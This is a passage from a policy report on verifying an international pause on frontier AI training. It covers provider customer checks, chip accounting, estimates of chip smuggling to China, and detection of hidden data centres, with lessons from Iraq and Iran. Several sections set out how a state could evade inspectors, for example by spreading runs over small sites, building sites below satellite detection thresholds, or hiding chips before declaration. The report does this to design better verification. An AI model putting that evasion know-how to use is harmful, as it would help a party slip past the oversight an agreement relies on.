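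The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of chips reaching forbidden users. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

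The threshold would work much better for some pause limits than for others. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100e would take more than ten years to complete the reference run but only 38 days to reach the draft treaty's limit for new models. Because the threshold applies to a site or a linked group of sites, catching a customer that rents smaller amounts from unconnected providers would require pooled records.

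### What would carry over to a pause

For a pause, the most useful parts of the US rule are its duty to trace ultimate ownership and its coverage of chips whose use changes after the sale. A treaty could adopt both, but it would have to apply them to every customer, so that a Chinese company renting in Malaysia and an American one renting in Texas faced the same checks.

The licence test would not carry over to a pause, because it depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, while legality under a pause would also depend on what the computing power is used for. One company could lawfully rent 50,000 H100e for inference, while another could break the agreement by training on 160. Recommender systems would be exempt but also need training, so a provider that grants the exemption has to know what its customer is training, which it can't learn from ownership papers or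 invoices.

Customer checks are therefore most useful for helping inspectors decide where to use their other tools. Inspectors can use ownership and payment records to link one customer's rentals, then use chip readings, re-running and taps to establish what those chips are doing. Pooling the records would be feasible with a modest number of providers, but every country with a sizeable rental market would have to take part, because customers could still rent from even a single large provider outside the pool.

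### If the provider or its government colludes

A dishonest provider can invent customers, misstate how many chips its customers rent and alter the readings that an honest provider could vouch for. Inspectors then face the same problem as with diversion by an operator, and need protected hardware and their own measurements. They can still compare the provider's account with records it doesn't control, such as the supplier's sales records, foreign bank records and the site's power consumption.

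The Megaspeed case shows how slowly an investigation into a computing provider can move. The company rents computing power to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents visited its sites with the Singapore police, according to the US government's account in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, at least 22 months after the first inquiry began. Three 180-day training runs could have finished one after another in that time. Under a pause, inspectors would need the power to examine a provider's chips within days, before they had proved anything about its customers.

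A colluding government can do more to hide who rents the computing power, because it controls the company register, the domestic banks and the inspectors' access. US officials already need advance permission, which can take months, to check on chipmaking equipment in China, and Chinese security staff escort them on the visit, according to a congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP. If inspectors needed the same kind of permission to see rental records, those records would be weak evidence against the government that granted it.

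The US rule relies on penalties to discourage host governments from helping. This may work on countries that need American chips and markets, but it is less suited to an agreement between rivals of similar strength. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded to the rule by warning of countermeasures. If both countries joined a pause, it would have to give each side's inspectors direct access to providers in the other country.

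Renting abroad creates more potential witnesses. A government that trains secretly in a foreign data centre must rely on the provider, its staff and perhaps the landlord and host government to stay silent, and it fully controls none of them. At home, it can order providers to cooperate. Customer checks therefore work best against private companies and against governments that rent abroad, but offer little protection against a government that diverts chips on its own territory.

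## Counting the chips that were never declared

Inspectors can use chip readings, network taps and customer records only on chips they know about. If a government never declared some of its chips, it could train a forbidden model on them without any of these checks detecting it. Chip accounting can reveal that undeclared chips exist by comparing the chips a country should have with the ones inspectors can find.

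### The calculation and its errors

The calculation has six steps:

1. Inspectors collect production records from the factories, ideally with a serial number for each chip.
2. They use sales records to find out who first bought each chip. Scher and colleagues would ask for several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro.
3. They adjust for chips that the first buyer resold, especially across a border.
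4. They subtract chips that have broken or been scrapped, if the owner can prove it.
5. They visit the declared sites, count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the register.
6. They subtract the located chips from the total that should exist.

The table applies this to the hypothetical country with 1 million declared H100e. The figures are invented, including the errors.

| Entry | H100e | Likely error |
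|---|---|---|
| Imported | +900,000 | 18,000 (2%) |
| Made in the country | +200,000 | 20,000 (10%) |
| Resold abroad | −50,000 | 10,000 (20%) |
| Scrapped before the agreement | −30,000 | 15,000 (50%) |
| In lawful sets of 16 or fewer | −10,000 | 5,000 (50%) |
| Located at declared sites | −1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| **Unlocated** | **10,000** | **33,000** |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 33,000 H100e. The country could then be hiding anywhere from zero to 43,000 H100e, and 43,000 would be enough for two reference runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 69,000 H100e.

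Counting chips at declared sites adds almost nothing to the error, although it probably takes the most inspectors. The larger errors come from entries that depend on old paperwork. Halving the errors for imports, domestic production and scrapped chips would reduce the total error to about 19,000 H100e, still more than the 16,200 required for the reference run.

Honest mistakes can also be large. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Serial numbers would help inspectors avoid counting a chip twice, but a mistake in any entry would still change the number of chips that seem to be missing.

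### Why track chips instead of searching for data centres

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, mainly because a cheater could spread a training run over several small sites. They think a government could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips if it could get the chips. A site that size draws about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Even if spreading the work increased the computing needed by 30%, an illustrative figure they use, five such sites would be enough for the reference run.

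A search for data centres would also find many that are not used for AI. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that non-AI work accounted for more than 80% of data centres' power consumption. Some of these buildings house classified government networks, and a rival's inspectors would struggle to get in. Inspectors who did get in would still have to look for AI chips.

AI chips come from few places. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for making them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory these chips need.

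This argument is strong for chips made after monitoring begins, but weaker for chips already sold. A shortfall also shows only how many chips may be missing, not where they are. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend relying mainly on monitoring chips, but also monitoring data centre construction.

### Smuggling to China

The best evidence on how many chips can go missing comes from smuggling. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, forecast that smugglers might get at most about 4% of the AI chips made worldwide in 2025 into China. In testimony to a US House committee, Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling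 networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, and would be enough for 40 reference runs at once.

Indictments and press investigations identify nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. About 90% of these come from two cases:

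- **Supermicro.** US prosecutors accuse employees of this server maker of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, equal to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, though it says that most of the servers one customer ordered went there.
- **Megaspeed.** This cloud provider imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

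The Megaspeed figure shows how uncertain chip records can be. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, puts the company's imports at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. The Financial Times investigation mentioned earlier attributed the same sum to a Malaysian affiliate in a single year. An inspector would need the individual shipping records to find out which is right.

### Two ways to estimate what nobody saw

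Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China.

The first estimate starts with the known cases of diversion. It reduces their total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then divides by the estimated share of smuggling that investigators have detected. For example, if 130,000 H100e from the known cases reached China and investigators detected 25% of all smuggling, the total is 520,000. With a detection rate of 10%, the total is 1.3 million, and with 80%, it is about 160,000.

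Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80%, with 25% as the central value. It bases this partly on tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. The resulting central estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second estimate uses the market in China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters found 70 to 100 distributors in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per seller are even less certain, with a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for most of the period. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips directly. The central estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

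The two estimates overlap, which is some reassurance that neither is wildly wrong. Epoch AI combines them by averaging simulated results from each, which narrows the range. The result may be too narrow, because the methods share some evidence. Five small cases appear in both lists, and some of the chips that reporters saw on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reached a similar figure. Extrapolating from known cases, it estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They warn that the sellers' figures are probably unreliable.

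The next table uses Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | Estimate by | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| To the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| To the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

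The estimates differ more when measured in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer, faster models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI took several of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. A mistake by CNAS could therefore have affected all three.

Public records alone contain very little evidence of the trade. C4ADS searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy about 430 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. C4ADS also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It counted only chips explicitly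 named in the documents and says its totals almost certainly understate the trade.

### What smuggling can't tell an inspector

The United States has to enforce its export controls from outside China. It has no inspectors there who can search freely for chips, and selling restricted chips is legal once they are inside the country. The American effort has also been small. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security spent about $55 million a year on enforcing all its export controls.

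Private smuggling should become much harder under a pause, because the receiving government would have promised to find the chips itself and foreign inspectors could check its work. No country has ever tried to register all its AI chips, so we can only guess how much harder it would be.

But a government that wanted to cheat could be harder to catch than a smuggler. Reporters found smugglers because smugglers have to advertise for customers. A government that kept chips for its own use would not need to advertise, so Epoch AI's second method would not work against it. Epoch AI notes that journalists have more trouble learning about schemes that buyers run internally.

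Smuggled chips also complicate the accounts of honest countries. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 10,000 chips and secretly sold them to a buyer in China. Malaysia would appear to be missing 10,000 chips, and China would have 10,000 more than its import records explain. If China declared them, inspectors could match the serial numbers and clear Malaysia, but otherwise they might investigate the wrong country. Inspectors therefore need one set of accounts for the whole world.

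Owners of smuggled chips would be more likely to declare them if the agreement didn't punish the original purchase. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips from their owners or offering subsidised electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site. Governments would also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody could later repair them and use them in secret.

### Gathering the largest clusters first

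In an appendix to the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues set out a more gradual schedule than the treaty's 120-day deadline. Owners would have to report every cluster above 16 H100e by day 100, but the authorities would have up to two years to find the smallest ones.

The next table compares the schedule with the time the smallest cluster in each group would need to reach the draft's training limits. It uses the draft's optimistic assumptions about speed.

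| Clusters above | Monitored by | Time to 10^24 FLOP (new model) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (existing model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years | 73 days |

For new models, each deadline falls close to the time that the smallest cluster in the group would need to break the limit. Larger clusters in the same group could break it sooner. For example, a cluster of 900 H100e could train a forbidden new model in 13 days but would not come under monitoring until day 100. For further training of existing models, the schedule is much too slow, even for the smallest clusters in each group.

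Starting with the largest clusters still makes sense if inspectors are scarce. A few sites hold most of the world's AI chips, and their size makes them easy to find. On day 1, staff would go to the big data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. By day 10, they would have used sales records and interviews to find the medium-sized clusters. Most clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move to larger, monitored sites, and inspectors would accompany major transfers.

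Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach gives governments more opportunities to hide chips. One remedy would be to require each government to report the serial numbers of all its chips on day 1, without waiting for the chips to be moved. Inspectors might not be able to visit the smaller sites for months, but they would have a record of any reported chip that later disappeared.

### Chips from before the start date

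A chip made after the start date would be under observation from the factory to its declared site. After that, its owner would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving it. A chip made three years earlier may have only a sales record naming its first buyer. It could since have changed hands several times, crossed a border or gone to a repair shop, and no one would have had to report it.

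Old chips that have broken are also hard to verify. The draft's requirement for certified destruction can't apply to chips that owners threw away before the agreement. If inspectors accept the owners' word, a cheater could claim that hidden chips had been scrapped, but if they reject it, honest owners will seem to be hiding chips that no longer exist. In the invented accounts above, a 50% error in this entry alone is 15,000 H100e, nearly enough for the reference run.

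A government that expected negotiations to produce an agreement could also set chips aside before it had to submit a register. Inspectors could then check every later transfer perfectly and still miss those chips, because the starting count never included them.

Records that governments start keeping before an agreement would therefore be especially valuable. CNAS recommends that the United States require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a restricted chip, and that chip designers add software that lets owners prove where a chip is. These measures are meant to counter smuggling, but they would also give inspectors a more reliable starting count. Scher and colleagues consider location software useful mainly against private owners, since an owner could decline to install it and a government could probably defeat it on current chips.

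Old chips should become less of a problem over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and replacements would come from monitored factories. If 10% of hidden chips failed each year, a stock of 20,000 H100e would fall to about 10,600 after six years. That decline is too slow to help in a pause of a year or two. Even in a longer pause, better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed faster than the hidden chips wear out, unless the pause also slowed research.

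### Chips that a country makes itself

When a country imports a chip, the foreign seller has a record of the sale. If the country makes the chip itself, one government may control the factory, the buyer and all the records. Inspectors should therefore estimate the error separately for domestic production and for imports.

This entry is likely to grow. US officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could produce at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that China plans to spend that sum over five years and get at least 80% of the technology, including the chips, from domestic suppliers. As China uses more of its own chips, inspectors can learn less from Nvidia's sales records.

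Inspectors can't calculate a factory's chip output from its silicon use alone. Each silicon wafer holds many chips, and only some of them work. The share that works, called the yield, is usually a trade secret and changes as production improves. If a factory processes enough wafers for 400,000 chips, it produces 200,000 working chips at a yield of 50% and 220,000 at 55%. An error of five percentage points in the inspectors' yield estimate could therefore hide 20,000 chips, which is more than the reference run needs.

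Inspectors can also estimate chip production from memory shipments. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the number of stacks per chip is known for each model. If a factory received enough memory for 220,000 chips but reported only 200,000, inspectors could ask what happened to the memory for the other 20,000. This check works best if the memory comes from abroad, because a government that also controls the memory factory could falsify both sets of records.

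Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor the production of memory and processors, and the packaging, testing and assembly of the finished chips. A factory that couldn't feasibly be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. They cite the INF Treaty, a 1987 arms-control treaty that let inspectors watch the exits of former missile factories and weigh or X-ray large vehicles. Chips need closer inspection than missiles because they are small and their capabilities aren't obvious from the outside.

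Chinese inspectors would have the same doubts about factories in the United States and might not trust a Taiwanese company's records, so each side would need access to the other's production lines.

### The hidden chips in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed scenario of a pause-like agreement, assumes that some chips will go missing. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published it as a recommendation for governments, not a prediction. In the scenario, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July, the United States and China slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. They control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit.

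Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

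In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the time. If 1.5% of the world's chips were missing, that would be 3 million H100e, six times as many. The figures are compatible if the 1.5% refers to the cheating country's own chips and that country has about 33 million H100e, a sixth of the world's total.

The 98.5% estimate is plausible but unproven. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smugglers moved about 3% of the world's computing power despite export controls, so an agreement with inspectors on both sides might well reduce the missing share to 1.5%. But those smugglers were private, whereas the scenario involves a government that prepares in advance. In the hypothetical country with 1 million H100e, locating 98.5% of the chips would leave 15,000 missing, enough to complete the reference run in 194 days.

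The covert project in the scenario is far larger, with 500,000 H100e, and could complete the reference run in about six days. The team behind the scenario is still fairly relaxed about it, because they compare it with the computing power everyone else has. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one team member says a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading AI companies had before the deal. The team estimates from its modelling that such a project has about a 10% chance of secretly building AI better than top human experts before 2040. They think the deal itself is more likely to collapse or seriously weaken by then, with a chance of about 50%.

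These odds depend on how the team expects AI research to progress. Another commenter asked whether the model allows for a completely new design that needs much less computing power. The reply was that such leaps seem rare at levels of computing power far below the frontier, and that researchers have long tried and failed to copy the brain's design. If such a leap did happen, a covert project might catch up much sooner.

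A covert project's odds also depend on whether lawful projects keep advancing. In Plan A, approved companies keep training better models under supervision, so a covert project has to catch up with them as they improve. Under the draft treaty, 500,000 H100e at 40% utilisation could exceed the limit for new models in an hour and a half. A stricter pause might therefore fail with a number of missing chips that would be tolerable under Plan A.

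## Finding the sites where undeclared chips run

If the accounts show that 15,000 chips are missing, inspectors still have to find the building where the chips are running. The building needs electricity, cooling, construction workers, operators and funding, all of which leave evidence. That evidence gets weaker as the site gets smaller, and the reference run of 10^26 FLOP would fit in a site that a satellite search could easily miss.

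### What a hidden site gives away

| Clue | How inspectors can pick it up | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite images, building permits | Warehouses, factories |
| Heat and cooling equipment | Satellite and infrared images | Hospitals, hotels, cryptocurrency mines |
| Power use | Grid records | Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, heavy industry |
| Specialised purchases | Supplier and customs records | Lawful data centres |
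| Staff | Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | Any secret government project |
| Money | Bank reports, financial intelligence | Ordinary large investments |

Satellites are most useful for monitoring construction. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and construction changes a large area of ground. In April 2025, the developer of a 100-megawatt (MW) site in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August.

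Once a site is running, there is less to see from above, but infrared images can show whether it is in use. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one of a large data centre in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 metres, showing activity in the cooling systems and substations. Heat shows that a building uses a lot of power, but not whether the power is used to train AI or, as at this site, to mine bitcoin.

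Grid records have the same weakness. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, which most commercial buildings don't, but other industries do too, including cryptocurrency mining. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Foreign inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, or a spy inside it, to get the records. Grid records also don't cover a site that generates its own electricity.

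Supplier records are useful because a training cluster needs much more than AI chips. One published design for 8,192 chips uses 292 network switches, so the 16,200 H100e in the reference run would need nearly 600. Data centres also need transformers, chillers and backup generators. Searching such records has a nuclear precedent. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a project in which NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, and C4ADS found that publicly available data can identify high-risk nuclear trade. As with chips, such searches work less well if a country makes the equipment itself.

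A hidden cluster also needs constant repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, almost exactly the size of the reference run, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a 180-day run would have about 1,400. Many of these would need a technician, so spare parts and skilled staff would have to keep arriving throughout the run.

Any of those staff could reveal the site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests copying the US programme that pays people who report financial fraud. That programme paid three whistleblowers a total of $83 million for exposing how the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Their information led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. A government hiding a site could stop employees from contacting inspectors, so the paper also proposes regular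 interviews in person.

The same study proposes that banks should report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. The chips for the reference run would alone cost about $500 million at mid-2025 prices. A private company would struggle to spend that much unnoticed, but a government could include the cost in a secret defence budget.

Short-notice inspections can show whether a suspicious building holds undeclared chips, but inspectors can't make many of them. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would make nine during a 180-day training run. If satellite images and grid records left 100 suspicious buildings, one of which held the hidden cluster, inspecting nine at random would give a 9% chance of finding it. If a whistleblower or a customs record narrowed the list to 20, the chance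 would rise to 45%.

### How much power the reference run needs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. At that rate, the reference run's 16,200 H100e would draw about 21 MW, roughly as much as 21,000 American homes.

Other sources give similar figures. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s and their network switches, or 24 MW for the reference run. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of capacity for its computing equipment, a ratio that gives 19 MW for the reference run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that a whole site, including cooling, typically needs about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment,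 so the total would be 25 MW.

Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI projects that the Nebraska site will have 904,000 H100e and 395 MW of power by the third quarter of 2028. At that ratio, a site for the reference run would need only about 9 MW. This drop in power needs matters most for chips that exist when a pause begins. After that, if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a cheater has to rely on the older, less efficient chips it has already hidden.

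A cheater who spread the run over one year would need only about 10 MW, and one who spread it over two years would need about 5 MW.

### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, looked at how the visible signs of a data centre change with its size. Their main clue is the cooling equipment.

| Site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above this power |
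|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | about 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | about 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100e would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it stands out because it needs so much cooling for its size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 H100e has ordinary-looking cooling equipment, and a site with 100 has no distinctive visible features.

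Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin, as it comes from one test of a data-centre classifier built by Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection gets much worse.

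Other researchers are more cautious. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and poorly suited to finding data centres in unknown locations. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a similar warning from Epoch AI, which finds sites through news reports, permits and existing databases as well as images. Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure sites, and says the many data centres below 100 MW could together provide significant computing power.

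The two thresholds differ partly because recognising a data centre is easier than finding one. A classifier can look at one building and decide whether it is a data centre. To find a hidden site, inspectors would have to check every building that might be one. If a country had 100,000 such buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones, it would produce about 1,000 false suspects. (Both numbers are invented.)

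The reference run draws 21 MW, which falls between the two thresholds. Inspectors would probably recognise the building as a data centre if they had a reason to look at it, but they might never look. The smallest runs that the draft treaty forbids are far below both thresholds. For example, 160 H100e could train a forbidden new model in 180 days while drawing about 0.2 MW.

Images are even less useful if the undeclared chips are inside a declared data centre. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, but the true cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate. At a declared 100 MW site, an extra 21 MW would be well within that error. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the data centre's design with the actual building, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear plants, which could reveal hidden rooms.

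### Can a frontier-scale site stay hidden?

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that data centres large enough for the leading developers cannot be hidden because they use too much power and space. The paper cites Epoch AI's database of the world's largest AI data centres.

The database is good evidence that outsiders can track large sites whose owners aren't hiding them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the most common and useful sources are satellite images, permits and company statements. A secret project could avoid the last two. Even without deliberate concealment, the database covered only about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025. Much of the rest is probably in smaller or less well documented sites, which researchers might still be able to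 find. But the database can't be used to estimate how many sites they have missed.

Koopmanschap and Barten think sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out if their operators deliberately conceal them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also say the effect of concealment is highly uncertain and hasn't been studied enough.

Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, an underwater data centre with 100,000 H100e. They conclude that a government willing to accept high costs and long delays could probably build one, and that it might go undetected once it was running. Construction would be much easier to spot because few shipyards and ships can do the work, and later repairs would probably expose the site. They think a cheater would be more likely to choose a site on land, where maintenance is easier and construction attracts less attention.

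Rahman's claim is therefore most convincing for the largest sites, which draw hundreds of megawatts and take years to build. It is less certain at 100,000 H100e, and it doesn't hold for the reference run. Training a model near the frontier doesn't require one of the largest data centres. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5, which was at the frontier when it came out in 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A 21 MW site could have trained it in about 120 days. The leading companies use far larger sites because they want results sooner, run many experiments and serve millions of customers.

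### Spreading the chips over many sites

Rahman finds that a developer could also spread a large training run over many small sites, although this would take more hardware than a single cluster. Images and grid records would then be of little use, because each site would look ordinary. Rahman rates the other countermeasures as follows:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against a state |
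|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, not test results, and none is above medium against a state. A chip registry is the strongest measure overall because a scattered run needs more chips, so more must go unaccounted for. But the location checks need features that existing chips lack. Inspections become more useful once inspectors have found one site, since it may contain evidence of the others. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, because a scattered run can continue after losing a few.

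Whistleblowers are more likely when there are more sites, because each site needs people to install and maintain the chips. Suppose 200 people know about a run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. This is one reason to expect whistleblower programmes to work much better against a company than against a government that controls the police and the borders.

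### What Iraq hid before 1991

Nuclear inspectors have had to look for undeclared sites for decades. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) tries to estimate very roughly how much could go undetected, both in undeclared stocks that a country already has and in new production at secret plants. AI inspectors could similarly report the largest hidden site they might have missed, since they can rarely prove that a country has none.

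Iraq is the best-known case of a large programme that inspectors missed. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, regularly inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre. The inspectors' job was to confirm that the declared material was still there, and it was. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and was building an industrial plant at Tarmiya. The programme used a 1940s method, based on large electromagnets, that most foreign experts considered obsolete.

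Foreign intelligence agencies also missed most of the programme. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned, records that the American target list contained two nuclear sites when the war began in January 1991. Inspectors later found more than 20.

Iraq's defeat in that war exposed the programme. The United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and a defector told them about the enrichment work. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site they were trying to enter. Iraq admitted to the programme the next month.

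The IAEA then changed its rules. In 1992, its board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, and it called on governments to report new nuclear plants as soon as they decided to build them. In 1997, it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. Countries that join must declare more of their activities, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and give inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also sample dust and soil for traces of undeclared work.

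### Iran's undeclared enrichment plants

In August 2002, an exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. At the time, Iran had accepted neither the early-reporting rule nor the Additional Protocol. Its older agreement required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building one in secret was not in itself a violation. Inspectors who visited in 2003 found a pilot plant and underground halls for tens of thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Later that year, samples from a workshop in Tehran contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran admitted to unreported enrichment tests.

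Iran had agreed to report new plants earlier than the 180-day rule required, but in 2007 it said it would go back to that rule. In September 2009, it told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building the plant in secret for years. Their intelligence agencies had already been watching it. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges and was still unfinished.

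Routine visits to declared sites uncovered none of these plants. Insiders, exiles and spies provided the first leads, and inspectors with wider access then established what the sites were for. An AI agreement would therefore need to give inspectors the right to inspect undeclared buildings from the start, and a way to receive and use foreign intelligence. It should also require governments to report a data centre when they decide to build it. Otherwise, a government caught with a half-built site could say it had intended to declare it later.

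Inspectors could have less time to find a hidden AI cluster than a hidden enrichment plant. Natanz and Fordow came to light before they had enriched any uranium, because they took years to build. A hidden AI cluster could finish the reference run in 180 days, and a government that reused an existing building could avoid much of the construction.

### The claim of a 15% error

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would have intelligence agencies do much of the searching for hidden data centres, partly because governments might want an agreement before technical checks are ready. It recommends combining spies' reports, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply records. How useful this approach is depends on how accurate intelligence estimates are.

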